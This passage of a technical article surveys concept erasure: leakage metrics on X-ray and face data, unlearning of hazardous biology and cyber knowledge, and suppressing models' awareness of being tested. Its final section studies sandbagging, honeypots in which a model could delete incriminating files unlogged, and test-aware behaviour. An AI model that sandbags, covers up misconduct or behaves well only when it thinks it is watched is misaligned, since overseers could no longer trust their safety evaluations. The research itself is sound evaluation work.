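Guerner and colleagues changed the measure instead. In their toy language, each verb occurs in only one number, so an ordinary measure penalises an eraser for leaving the verb in place. They therefore combined the concept part of one vector with the rest of another, chosen independently, and measured how much the rest reveals about the concept. By this measure, LEACE removed 78% of the information about verbal number from GPT-2 Large and 76% from Llama 2, and kept essentially all the other information about the next word. Averaged over all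 their concepts, it removed only 64%. This is a sensible test of whether an eraser found the concept's own direction, but it can't show whether the eraser protects privacy, because an attacker gets ordinary vectors with the correlations intact.

### Attacks weaker than the permitted label

The score reachable from W alone is 0.8 for the CV screener, as calculated earlier. Even if an attack on the erased vectors scores less than this, the vectors may still contain information beyond what profession reveals.

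The earlier drawing shows why that is wrong. Ranking applicants on the single number that LEACE leaves gives an AUROC of at most 0.64, even though anyone who knows an applicant's profession can tell their gender exactly from that number. The overall AUROC hides this because 64% of the pairs it compares consist of a female nurse and a male engineer.

Conditional AUROC removes such pairs from the comparison. It is the probability that an attacker's score ranks a woman above a man when both have the same profession:

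conditional AUROC = Σ_w v_w × AUROC(Z among inputs with W = w).

The weight v_w is the share of all same-profession pairs that come from profession w. In the drawing, the conditional AUROC is 1. He and colleagues let the attacker see W because a recipient may know or be able to predict it.

If the vectors contain no information about gender beyond what profession provides, the conditional AUROC is 0.5, but a result of 0.5 doesn't prove this. The attacker may be too weak, or heavy leakage in a small profession may barely change the overall figure when a large profession has none. The AUROC is therefore also worth reporting for each value of W.

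### Losses by subgroup and control concept

Average task accuracy can hide damage in a similar way. For a yes-or-no task, He and colleagues split the task AUROC into four parts, according to whether the positive and negative examples in each pair have the concept. This separates the comparisons that global erasure makes harder, such as comparing a female nurse with a male engineer, from those it makes easier.

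Control concepts reveal damage to information that the task doesn't use. Avitan and colleagues train a probe for each control concept before and after erasure and measure how much accuracy falls. They then compare erasers by setting the same limit on this drop, for example 3 percentage points, and counting how many concepts each eraser can handle within it.

The choice of controls makes a large difference. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 attributes, one at a time, in tests on photographs of faces. When the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the erased one, Obliviator kept damage within 3 points for 29 attributes, but it did so for only 15 when the controls were the five most correlated. Their own method, MANCE++, did so for 40 and 34 respectively. A tester who checks only unrelated controls will therefore miss much of the damage. Similarly, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*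 (2026) erases knowledge of a topic from language models and then tests them on neighbouring topics as well as on general knowledge.

A control that is closely correlated with the erased concept can be misleading, though. When Avitan and colleagues erased the attribute "male", the most correlated control was wearing lipstick. A lipstick probe may partly rely on sex, in which case its accuracy will fall even if the eraser removes no information about lipstick. Measuring the probe's accuracy separately for men and women avoids this problem.

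### Collapsed lungs and chest tubes

He and colleagues applied these measures to 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Experts had marked whether each image showed a collapsed lung (W) and whether it showed a chest tube (Z). A collapsed lung appears in 3,196 images, a tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253. A collapsed lung therefore appears in 88% of images with a tube but only 11% of the others, and the score reachable from the diagnosis alone is 0.886.

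The main experiment used vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on other chest X-rays:

1. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and held out each group in turn for testing.
2. They used most of the remaining patients to fit LEACE and TC-LEACE, and to train probes for the diagnosis.
3. They trained the attackers on the erased vectors of the other patients. Each attacker was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.
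4. The ordinary attacker saw only the vectors, and the conditional attacker also saw the diagnosis.

The figures in the table are AUROCs, except in the last row, which gives a difference between two of them.

| | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube, ordinary attack | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
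| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear detection of collapsed lungs with a tube minus those without | +0.063 | −0.194 | +0.033 |

After LEACE, the vectors still leak information about the tube. Within diagnoses, the attacker detects it at 0.771, above the leakage threshold of about 0.58 set beforehand from attacks on shuffled labels. The two common tests both suggest that the vectors are safe to share. A linear probe on the fitting data scores 0.5, and the ordinary attack scores 0.804, which is lower than someone who already knew the diagnosis could score without the vectors.

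LEACE also made the linear diagnosis much worse. Nearly three quarters of the loss came from pairs in which one image had a tube and the other didn't. As the last row shows, collapsed lungs with a tube were easier to detect in the original vectors than those without, probably because the probe used the tube as a clue. LEACE overcorrected, making treated patients, those with a tube, much harder to diagnose. TC-LEACE left a little of the original advantage.

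TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the loss in linear diagnostic performance that LEACE caused, with about the same leakage within diagnoses. It also did better than LEACE on images without any tube, so the gain did not come only from keeping the tube as a clue. Neither method stopped the neural network from recovering the concept, as expected, since both methods are linear. A recipient with a neural network would also have lost little diagnostic performance under LEACE, so the case for TC-LEACE is strongest when recipients use linear models.

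In a follow-up analysis, the researchers fitted the erasers on the vectors to be released. Logistic regression within the two diagnoses then scored 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Much of TC-LEACE's remaining linear leakage in the main experiment therefore came from estimating its directions on other patients. A second analysis tested an existing defence for medical vectors, which subtracts the overall average difference between patients with and without a tube. This defence increased the neural network's score within diagnoses from 0.877 to 0.944. Part of the average difference was due to the diagnosis, so subtracting it created a new difference between patients with and without a tube who had the same diagnosis.

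### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

One medical example cannot show how the results depend on the strength of the correlation. He and colleagues therefore used CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept, and 85 pairs had enough images for every combination of the two labels. The association β is the difference between the proportion of images with the task label when the concept is present and the proportion when it is absent. Its absolute value ranged from zero to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling and high cheekbones.

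After LEACE was applied to vectors from four image models, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for every pair. On new people, linear attacks averaged 0.54–0.55, but attackers who knew the task label and could use a neural network averaged 0.86–0.90 among people with the same label. LEACE left more than 90% of the original conditional leakage, measured as how far the score was above 0.5.

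He and colleagues could also use the task AUROCs within each group to predict, before erasing anything, how much linear accuracy would fall on pairs that differed in the concept. Their predictions were off by about 0.003 on average, while the actual losses averaged 0.011–0.014. Someone deciding whether to use a global eraser could make this calculation first.

The researchers predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss compared with LEACE, averaged over all the pairs, without meaningfully increasing leakage. The loss fell to 0.004–0.007, and leakage within labels was slightly lower. But the prediction failed its test, because after correcting for twelve tests, the p-values for the reduced loss were 0.056–0.109, above the limit of 0.05. Most of the pairs were only weakly correlated, so there was little loss to avoid. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss for the most strongly correlated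 third of pairs, but did very slightly worse than LEACE for the least correlated third, possibly because it removes up to two directions instead of one.

TC-LEACE seems worthwhile when the task and concept are strongly associated, but the only evidence from a realistic setting is one pair of labels from one hospital. Only 170 of its images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the eraser and the attackers had few examples of that group to learn from. He and colleagues had also explored the X-ray data before writing down their hypotheses, whereas they kept most of the face data sealed. All the labels were yes-or-no, and the study included no nonlinear eraser for the conditional target.

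### Input pairs that change one route

Conditional AUROC measures what the vectors reveal, not which route the information took. To test a route, someone can write pairs of inputs that differ only along it and compare how much the model's output changes before and after erasure. Suppose that an employer considers names and club memberships unacceptable clues to gender but wants to keep nursing experience. The changes in an applicant's interview score might be:

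| Change to the CV | Before erasure | Intended result | Under-removal | Over-removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" becomes "Adam" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Women's hockey club" becomes "men's hockey club" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Two more years of nursing experience | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If the first figure became −1, the eraser would have overcorrected, and the name would now affect the result in the opposite direction. Changing the name and the club together is also useful, because their effects may cancel out or appear only in combination. If the eraser takes a gender label as an input, the label has to change too.

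Gao and colleagues used pairs of this kind in their hiring audit, changing only the name. Other changes are harder to isolate. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automatic system that tried to vary the length of CVs. In one pair, the longer CV listed a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the shorter one an associate degree from a community college. A language model checked the pairs and rated none of the CV-length pairs as acceptable. Because such CVs also differ in education, an eraser that removed length perfectly would appear to fail on them, and one that had destroyed information about education might appear to pass.

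A change can also be too weak for the model to detect. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) checked for this by asking the model for the applicant's race and gender instead of a hiring rating, and the answers closely matched the intended ones. Without such a check, an unchanged score might only mean that the model didn't detect the change. The pairs should also be tested in realistic prompts, since Karvonen and Marks found that details about the employer brought back bias in models that had looked fair in simpler tests.

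Researchers can compare vectors as well as outputs. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured, before and after LEACE, the distance between BERT's vectors for matched sentences. Erasing negation reduced the distance by about 10% at layer 11 but only 3% at layer 3. An equally large random edit made almost no difference, so LEACE had removed something specific to negation. The remaining distance could come from negation that LEACE failed to remove or from other differences between the sentences.

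### Data without the correlation

Another test uses held-out data in which the usual correlation is missing. A tester could start with 1,000 applicants in the proportions shown in the drawing and keep 100 from each combination of gender and profession. Gender then does not predict profession in this sample, so a screener that still relies on gender gets no benefit from it.

Kumar and colleagues' version looks at the cases that go against the correlation, here male nurses and female engineers. Their spuriousness score is

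|1 − (accuracy on these cases) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on these cases)|.

If a clean classifier is right on 80% of these examples and the screener on 60%, the score is 0.25. In the artificial dataset, where Kumar and colleagues could change the concept directly, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the resulting change in predictions.

It also helps to test the common cases, female nurses and male engineers. A screener that still uses gender will do badly on male nurses and female engineers, which indicates under-removal. Global erasure tends to bring the common cases closer together, so a screener that does unusually badly on them has probably lost information about profession.

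Balancing the data on profession removes only the correlation between gender and profession, so gender may still be related to age or region. It also doesn't remove false correlations, like the one between gender and determination among the nurses in the earlier example.

### Rival causal graphs

Every test so far assumes something about which routes exist, so it makes sense to repeat the tests under any other graph that informed people find plausible. In the X-ray results, the comparison between LEACE and TC-LEACE depends on whether inference through the diagnosis is acceptable. If it is, the two methods leak about equally, at 0.771 and 0.767. If it isn't, the ordinary attack is the relevant one, and TC-LEACE looks worse, at 0.857 against 0.804 for LEACE.

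A third possibility is that doctors insert tubes mainly when a large part of the lung has collapsed. The size of the collapse would then affect both the image and the treatment, and an attack that seems to detect the tube within a diagnosis would partly be detecting size. An eraser with the conditional target might remove information about size, which doctors may need. To test this, the hospital could use the outlines the experts drew to compare patients whose lungs have collapsed to a similar extent. If the attack's score then drops towards 0.5, most of the apparent leakage was size, and removing it was over-removal, at least for someone who only wants to block the tube's influence. If the attack still succeeds, the eraser has left the tube itself visible, which is under-removal under either graph.

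For each graph, the tester should write down in advance which measurements should reach chance and which should stay the same. An eraser that passes under all the graphs can be used without settling which graph is right. If it passes under some and fails under others, collecting more X-rays of the same kind may not help, because several graphs can fit the same data. It would be more useful for the hospital to ask its doctors how they decide who gets a tube.

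## Removing hazardous knowledge while keeping the science it rests on

Developers would like a language model to help a student revise for a virology exam without helping anyone build a biological weapon. If the concept to erase is the hazardous knowledge, its causal graph differs from the one for gender. Gender influences which profession someone enters, but nobody learns school biology by first learning how to make a weapon. The arrows run the other way:

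general biology → specialist virology → hazardous knowledge

general biology → medicine

Knowledge of computer attacks likewise rests on knowledge of programming. The model learned this hazardous knowledge during training, whereas gender is a property of the input text. Most methods for removing such knowledge, known as unlearning methods, therefore edit the model's weights and not just the representation of one input.

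### From effects to ingredients

Hazardous knowledge has few effects that anyone wants to keep, so people have to decide which parts of the underlying science can stay, rather than which effects can stay, as they did with gender. The permitted information is a cause of the concept, just as a collapsed lung is a cause of having a chest tube. The earlier advice was to keep a cause unless it would be unacceptable to infer the concept from it, but here people want to prevent that inference.

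The inference can also be much more reliable. An applicant's profession only allowed a good guess at gender, but general knowledge may let a model work out a hazardous conclusion exactly. Suppose an engineer deletes the fact that 17 × 24 = 408 from a model that can multiply. The model will produce 408 again as soon as somebody asks. The conditional target doesn't help, because it removes only what the vectors reveal about Z beyond the permitted information W. If the conclusion follows from W, then

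H(Z | W) = 0,

meaning that no uncertainty about Z remains once W is known. The edited model then has no conditional leakage and can still give the answer. Whether it does depends on how well it reasons, which none of the earlier formulas measure.

This makes erasure more expensive as models improve. Suppose that, of 1,000 legitimate questions, 600 need general biology but nothing more specialised, 40 need virology and 5 need a few key facts from which the hazardous conclusion follows. (The numbers are invented.)

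| What the model can work out by itself | What has to go | Legitimate questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| None of it | The conclusion | 0 |
| The conclusion from the key facts | The key facts too | 5 |
| The key facts from virology | Virology too | 45 |
| Virology from general biology | General biology too | 645 |

The bottom row is unrealistic for biology. Facts about a particular virus come from experiments, so a model that never learned them usually can't deduce them. The row is more realistic for computing, because a program's weaknesses are in its code, where anyone who understands the code well enough can look for them. Removal should therefore last longer in biology than in computing.

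### WMDP and the loss of virology

Much of the research on removing hazardous knowledge uses *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. It was published when models were far weaker than today's. Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so the benchmark covers precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge instead. In the terms used earlier, precursors and components are causes, while neighbours may be bystanders.

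They distinguished three levels of knowledge: general knowledge, which a model should keep; expert knowledge, which the questions test; and directly hazardous knowledge. Removing the expert level should keep a model from using general knowledge to reach hazardous knowledge. To check this, they used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the removal extended to more hazardous material.

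Their unlearning method, CUT, works as follows:

1. Record the model's representation of a sentence that calls it a novice at a topic, and subtract its representation of a sentence that calls it an expert.
2. Train the model to shift its representations of hazardous texts in the resulting direction.
3. Penalise any change in its representations of ordinary text from Wikipedia.

Later studies call the method RMU. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* describes it as pushing the representations towards random vectors instead. Li and colleagues applied CUT to biology and computer security in two models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B. The control subjects come from the MMLU test. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25%.

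| Questions | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Yi before | Yi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Hazard-related computing | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

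The overall scores hardly changed, but introductory virology was lost along with the hazardous material, as was most of Yi's knowledge of computer security. Yi also lost more of the underlying science, with its college computer science score falling 15 points, compared with 3 for Zephyr. Yi may have lost more because it had more knowledge to begin with, but the comparison is weak evidence for that because the two models come from different developers and Li and colleagues set the penalty in step 3 differently for each.

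The penalty partly explains the damage. It protected general Wikipedia text, so it did not single out the biology to keep. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers for this purpose, but found that CUT worked better when the protected text was unlike the hazardous text, because protecting similar text could restore the removed knowledge. Protecting the science that hazardous knowledge most directly rests on may therefore undo the removal.

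They also removed school subjects from Zephyr to see what other knowledge it would lose. Removing physics lowered accuracy in mathematics, which physics relies on, only from 34.6% to 33.5%, but the model had already been little better than guessing at mathematics. Removing international and professional law cut accuracy in jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

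Li and colleagues found that further training could restore what CUT had removed, so they recommend CUT only for models whose weights stay private. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. They filtered weapons-related biology out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strict filter discarded every document that contained at least two of 6,178 specialist terms. This removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept about half of them.

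They measured the result with the biology questions from WMDP, but other models could answer almost a third of these from the options alone. They therefore excluded those questions from one test, and in another had the model rate each answer without seeing the others.

| | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related questions, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
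| Hazard-related questions, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| All MMLU subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. It removed little general knowledge, and the milder filter removed almost none. The filtered models also withstood far more retraining on hazard-related text than models edited after training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in only a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. This fits the view that an experimental fact is hard to rebuild once it is missing.

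O'Brien and colleagues used the MMLU subjects outside biology, plus high-school and college biology, as controls. They left out virology because it overlaps too much with the hazard-related questions. That is reasonable if the goal is to remove virology, but virology was the control that revealed the damage in the WMDP study. Without it, their results don't show that a filtered model could still help the virology student.

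The filter seems to have removed a good deal of ordinary science. A sample of the documents discarded by the milder filter included a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B, a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, and an article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic. The medical papers make legitimate use of the same underlying knowledge as the hazardous material, while the basketball article only shares some vocabulary with it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to make fewer such mistakes.

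The filtered models could still understand biology. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer to a hazard-related question, the models performed well, even though they lacked the facts themselves. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such text, prevented this. But this safeguard impairs the model's ability to understand such text, so it could also stop the model from helping a doctor with similar material.

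O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on deliberately false biology papers, which often raised their scores on the hazard-related questions. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. If so, even knowing a field's vocabulary can help a model answer these questions.

### Edits to stored knowledge

Training a new model for every change of policy is expensive, so researchers have continued to look for more precise ways to edit finished models. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) present ELM, a method that uses the model's own ability to recognise text about a topic. ELM trains a small update to the weights that makes the model less likely to produce such text. They report nearly random scores on biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. They also report preserved performance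 on unrelated tasks, but these are an easy control, as the virology example showed.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tested ELM on neighbouring topics as well. Their own method, PISCES, edits the weights where a model is thought to store facts:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses a vector as a sum of simpler features, to take the weight vectors apart.
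2. Find the features that make the model produce words about the topic, and check them by hand.
3. Set those features to negative values in the vectors where they are strong, and put the vectors back together.

They erased eleven topics, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium, from versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They then asked open-ended questions about each topic and about its neighbours. The neighbours of Harry Potter, for instance, were *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained:

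| Method | Gemma: erased topic | Gemma: neighbours | Llama: erased topic | Llama: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 7.7 | 87.6 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 8.3 | 86.7 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 21.2 | 71.1 |

PISCES preserved neighbouring topics clearly better than ELM did. Its advantage over RMU was modest on Gemma and within the margin of error of about 5 points on Llama. It worked best for topics such as golf and baseball, for which the autoencoder had found clear features, and less well for uranium. That is discouraging, since uranium is closer to the knowledge people worry about. Facts about uranium may be spread across chemistry, geology and energy policy, with no feature of their own.

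These neighbours are also the wrong kind of control for hazardous knowledge. *The Lord of the Rings* shares a genre with *Harry Potter*, but nobody works out the plot of one from the other, whereas virology is part of what makes up the hazardous knowledge. A closer parallel would be to erase *Harry Potter* and then test what the model knows about English boarding schools.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* adds an edit at the start of the network, where the model turns each word or word fragment into a vector called an embedding. The method, EMBER, expresses these embeddings as sums of shared features, each applying to only a few words. It selects the features that are much stronger in words from texts about the topic than in words from neutral texts. It then subtracts those features from the relevant embeddings, which belong to at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

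EMBER works best in combination with other methods. In tests with 18 topics, such as cannabis and the Second World War, Llama's accuracy on neighbouring topics changed as follows:

| Form of question | Before erasure | RMU | RMU with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 92.4 | 78.0 | 81.6 |
| Open-ended | 79.3 | 44.9 | 56.4 |

EMBER recovered about a third of the open-ended loss, although accuracy on the erased topics also rose from 4.2% to 8.1%. EMBER also made the erasure more durable. After further training on texts about the erased topic, Llama's accuracy on that topic returned to 70% with RMU alone but only to 47% with EMBER added.

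RMU lowered scores on neighbouring topics by 14 points on multiple-choice questions and by 34 on open-ended ones. A model may still pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer produce that answer itself. The controls in the WMDP study and in *Deep Ignorance* were mostly multiple-choice, so those studies may understate the damage to neighbouring topics.

RMU also looks much worse in the EMBER study, where Llama kept 57% of its open-ended accuracy on neighbouring topics, than in the PISCES study, where it kept 87%. The topics and questions differ, but the settings probably matter more. The PISCES study judged erasure by open-ended questions, while the EMBER study chose settings that also stopped the model from recognising answers in a multiple-choice list, which usually takes a stronger edit. The loss of permitted knowledge therefore depends on how thoroughly someone wants to remove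 the topic, and it is hard to interpret a figure for either one without the other.

Even an edit to a few words can affect innocent uses. After researchers erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked to suggest a romantic film. Gemma, by contrast, could still describe Prince Harry after they erased Harry Potter from it.

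### Removing attack material from a capable model

Computer attacks are already a realistic misuse of models that anyone can download. British and American government institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive tasks but ahead of other models with downloadable weights, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

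A developer might respond by leaving material about attacks out of the next model's training data. Suppose the previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and the new model scores 80% without this material but would have scored 90% with it.

Removing the material lowers the new model's score from 90% to 80%. This doubles the share of the test it fails but cancels only a sixth of its improvement over the previous model. If the versions that scored 90% and 80% differ only in this material, most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, presumably from better programming and reasoning. We would expect this result from the graph when someone removes a topic but leaves its ingredients.

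The drop could also be this small because the filter missed a lot of relevant text, since a lesson on fixing a security flaw also explains the flaw. Training versions of the model with increasingly strict filters would be one way to find out. If the filter had missed material, the score should keep falling while ordinary programming ability stays intact. If the model rebuilds the knowledge, the score should level off until the filter starts to damage programming as well. New failures on tasks that need a specific fact, but not on those that mainly need careful reading of code, would also suggest that the model rebuilds the knowledge.

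In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering lowered one score to chance level, but that doesn't show it would work as well here. The study used small models, and its biology questions mostly measure recall, while a hacking test measures what a model can do. A small model's failure to recall a fact is weak evidence about whether a much stronger model could manage without that fact.

### Where to draw the line

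A wide ban would hurt some of the people who protect others. Security staff need to understand attacks to prevent them, and vaccine researchers need virology. Li and colleagues accept that most knowledge of computer security serves both attackers and defenders. They think biology offers better candidates for removal, such as the history of weapons programmes, which has little to do with developing treatments. In chemistry, they wrote questions to measure hazardous knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

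Even their line in biology is debatable. Over a fifth of their biology questions concern viral vectors, the modified viruses used to deliver gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but believe that the general public would gain little from easy access to this knowledge. A patient considering gene therapy, or a student hoping to work on it, might disagree. O'Brien and colleagues decline to settle where the boundary should be and adopt the WMDP questions as their target. Later work has thus taken one group of experts' 2024 judgement as its standard, with little further argument about individual subjects.

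The graph can at least narrow the disagreement. If a hazardous conclusion requires several pieces of knowledge together, removing any one that the model cannot work out from the rest is enough, so it makes sense to choose the one with the fewest legitimate uses. Someone then has to test the model on the subjects that piece directly builds on, using questions that students and defenders ask. If defenders need every piece whose removal would work, no edit to a single model can satisfy both sides.

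Developers can then give different people different access. Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the edited model and approved researchers and security professionals the original, which requires the developer to verify users' identities and intentions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a filtered model that can consult a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. This relies on filtered models' ability to understand what they read. Neither arrangement works for a model whose weights anyone can download, since attackers and defenders receive the same file.

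## Removing a model's awareness that it is being tested

A model's knowledge that it is being tested can make the test useless, though it harms nobody, unlike knowledge of how to build a weapon. Developers often examine a model's conduct with a honeypot, a staged scenario that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. The result is informative only if the model would act the same way if the opportunity were real. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. In its experiments with 13 benchmarks, 12 language models distinguished the two with an AUROC above 0.75.

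Models' awareness of being tested has already affected safety assessments. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to this awareness (Fortune, 2025). In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) mention a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

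Testers have therefore tried to suppress evaluation awareness inside the model to see whether it behaves differently, usually by steering. They find a direction u that separates test prompts from ordinary ones, then replace each vector v with v − αu, where α sets the strength. Unlike an eraser, which would give every prompt the same position along u, steering shifts them all by the same amount, so a large α can move a prompt further towards "ordinary use" than any real prompt would be.

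### Two routes from the same cues

A prompt can look like a test because of its format, an odd scenario or artificial stakes. These cues can influence behaviour in two ways:

test cues → belief "this is a test" → behaviour

test cues → judgement "this request is dangerous" → behaviour

A model may refuse a request in a test because it believes it is being tested or because it judges the request to be dangerous. "Belief" here means an internal state that varies with how much a prompt looks like a test and that influences the output. Testers want to block the influence of this belief. The influence of the judgement is legitimate, because a model should refuse dangerous requests in real use too.

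In one honeypot from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a model finds company emails about a compliance scan that could expose its own misconduct. It also learns that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a log. The convenient timing suggests that somebody staged the scene, but it also shows that deleting the files would be a cover-up.

Suspicion can also be useful outside tests, for instance when an assistant receives a forged invoice. The same system card, quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, argues that it is better for a model to doubt an outlandish real situation than to "play along with potentially harmful actions".

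Safety tests contain far more dangerous requests than ordinary use does, so the direction between the average representations of test prompts and ordinary prompts partly encodes danger, just as the gender direction partly encoded profession. Suppressing that direction would weaken the model's recognition of danger. Meeting the conditional target, with danger as the permitted label, requires dangerous and harmless examples of both test prompts and ordinary prompts.

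### Three explanations for worse behaviour

Suppose a model behaves worse after the edit. The belief may have been producing its good conduct, which is what the testers wanted to find out. But the edit may instead have removed the model's recognition of harm, or simply damaged the model. Three comparisons help to separate these explanations:

| Comparison | The belief produced the good conduct | The edit removed recognition of harm | The edit damaged the model |
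|---|---|---|---|
| Steer along random directions of equal size | Little extra misconduct | Little extra misconduct | Similar extra misconduct |
| Ask the edited model which actions are harmful | Answers stay accurate | Answers get worse | Answers may get worse, along with unrelated skills |
| Apply the edit to realistic and artificial versions of one task | Conduct worsens only in the artificial version | Conduct worsens in both | Conduct worsens in both |

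The last comparison also sets a target for the edit. If an unedited model misbehaves in 0% of artificial trials and 6% of realistic ones, and its belief that it is being tested explains the difference, a perfect edit should produce 6% in both. If the edited model misbehaved in 6% of artificial trials and 12% of realistic ones, that would mean the edit had also changed something other than the belief.

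Random directions are a rather lenient control, because a model may barely respond to a direction it never uses. Directions that encode real but unrelated concepts are better. Recognition of harm, a control concept, is not decisive either. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness might remind a model of its ethical principles, in which case the belief that it is being tested would affect its judgement of harm. Recognition of harm would then get worse even if the edit changed only that belief. The realistic version can still show whether the edit damaged recognition of harm directly, because a model that believes the situation is real never gets the reminder.

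### Steering Llama out of deliberate failure

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct questions such as whether it knew it was being evaluated, supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and took the average difference between the vectors for the two answers. On a separate set of prompts, this direction distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length.

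They then applied the probe to existing tests for deception. It classified as tests all the prompts in a set about insider trading and 94% of those in a set about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In both sets, it tended to rate scripted conversations in which the assistant deceived someone as more test-like than honest ones. Perhaps the model had learned that deception is common in tests. But the direction may also partly encode wrongdoing, in which case suppressing it would weaken the legitimate route.

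For the steering experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used 1,000 hazard-related questions from the WMDP benchmark. Llama answered 58.6% correctly, but only 15.6% when a prompt led it to sandbag. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each intervention recovered:

| Intervention | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| Steering along the probe directions | Under 5% |
| Steering along the best sparse-autoencoder feature | 25% |
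| Steering along a feature for Japanese emoticons | Up to 21.8% |
| Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt | 83% |

The emoticon feature did almost as well as the best feature, so much of the effect of steering may have come from disrupting the model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the features may have introduced "more targeted noise" instead of changing what the model believed. They suspect that Llama did not use the representation they found to sandbag on these questions, in which case a tester would learn nothing by suppressing it.

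One way around this is to train the dependence into a model deliberately. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda trained a model to behave differently under evaluation, then identified a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour, as Devbunova describes in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026). Because they had created the difference themselves, they could check the edit against it. Their result shows that steering can work, but it is weaker evidence about a dependence that arises by itself during ordinary training, which may be spread over more of the network.

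### Suppression in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran the most informative of these experiments before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers steered against two kinds of direction. Some came from contrasting descriptions, such as an assistant "undergoing testing" and one having a conversation with a user. Others were sparse-autoencoder features, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content". The results on three sets of staged scenarios were:

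| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test, before the edit | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | At most a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

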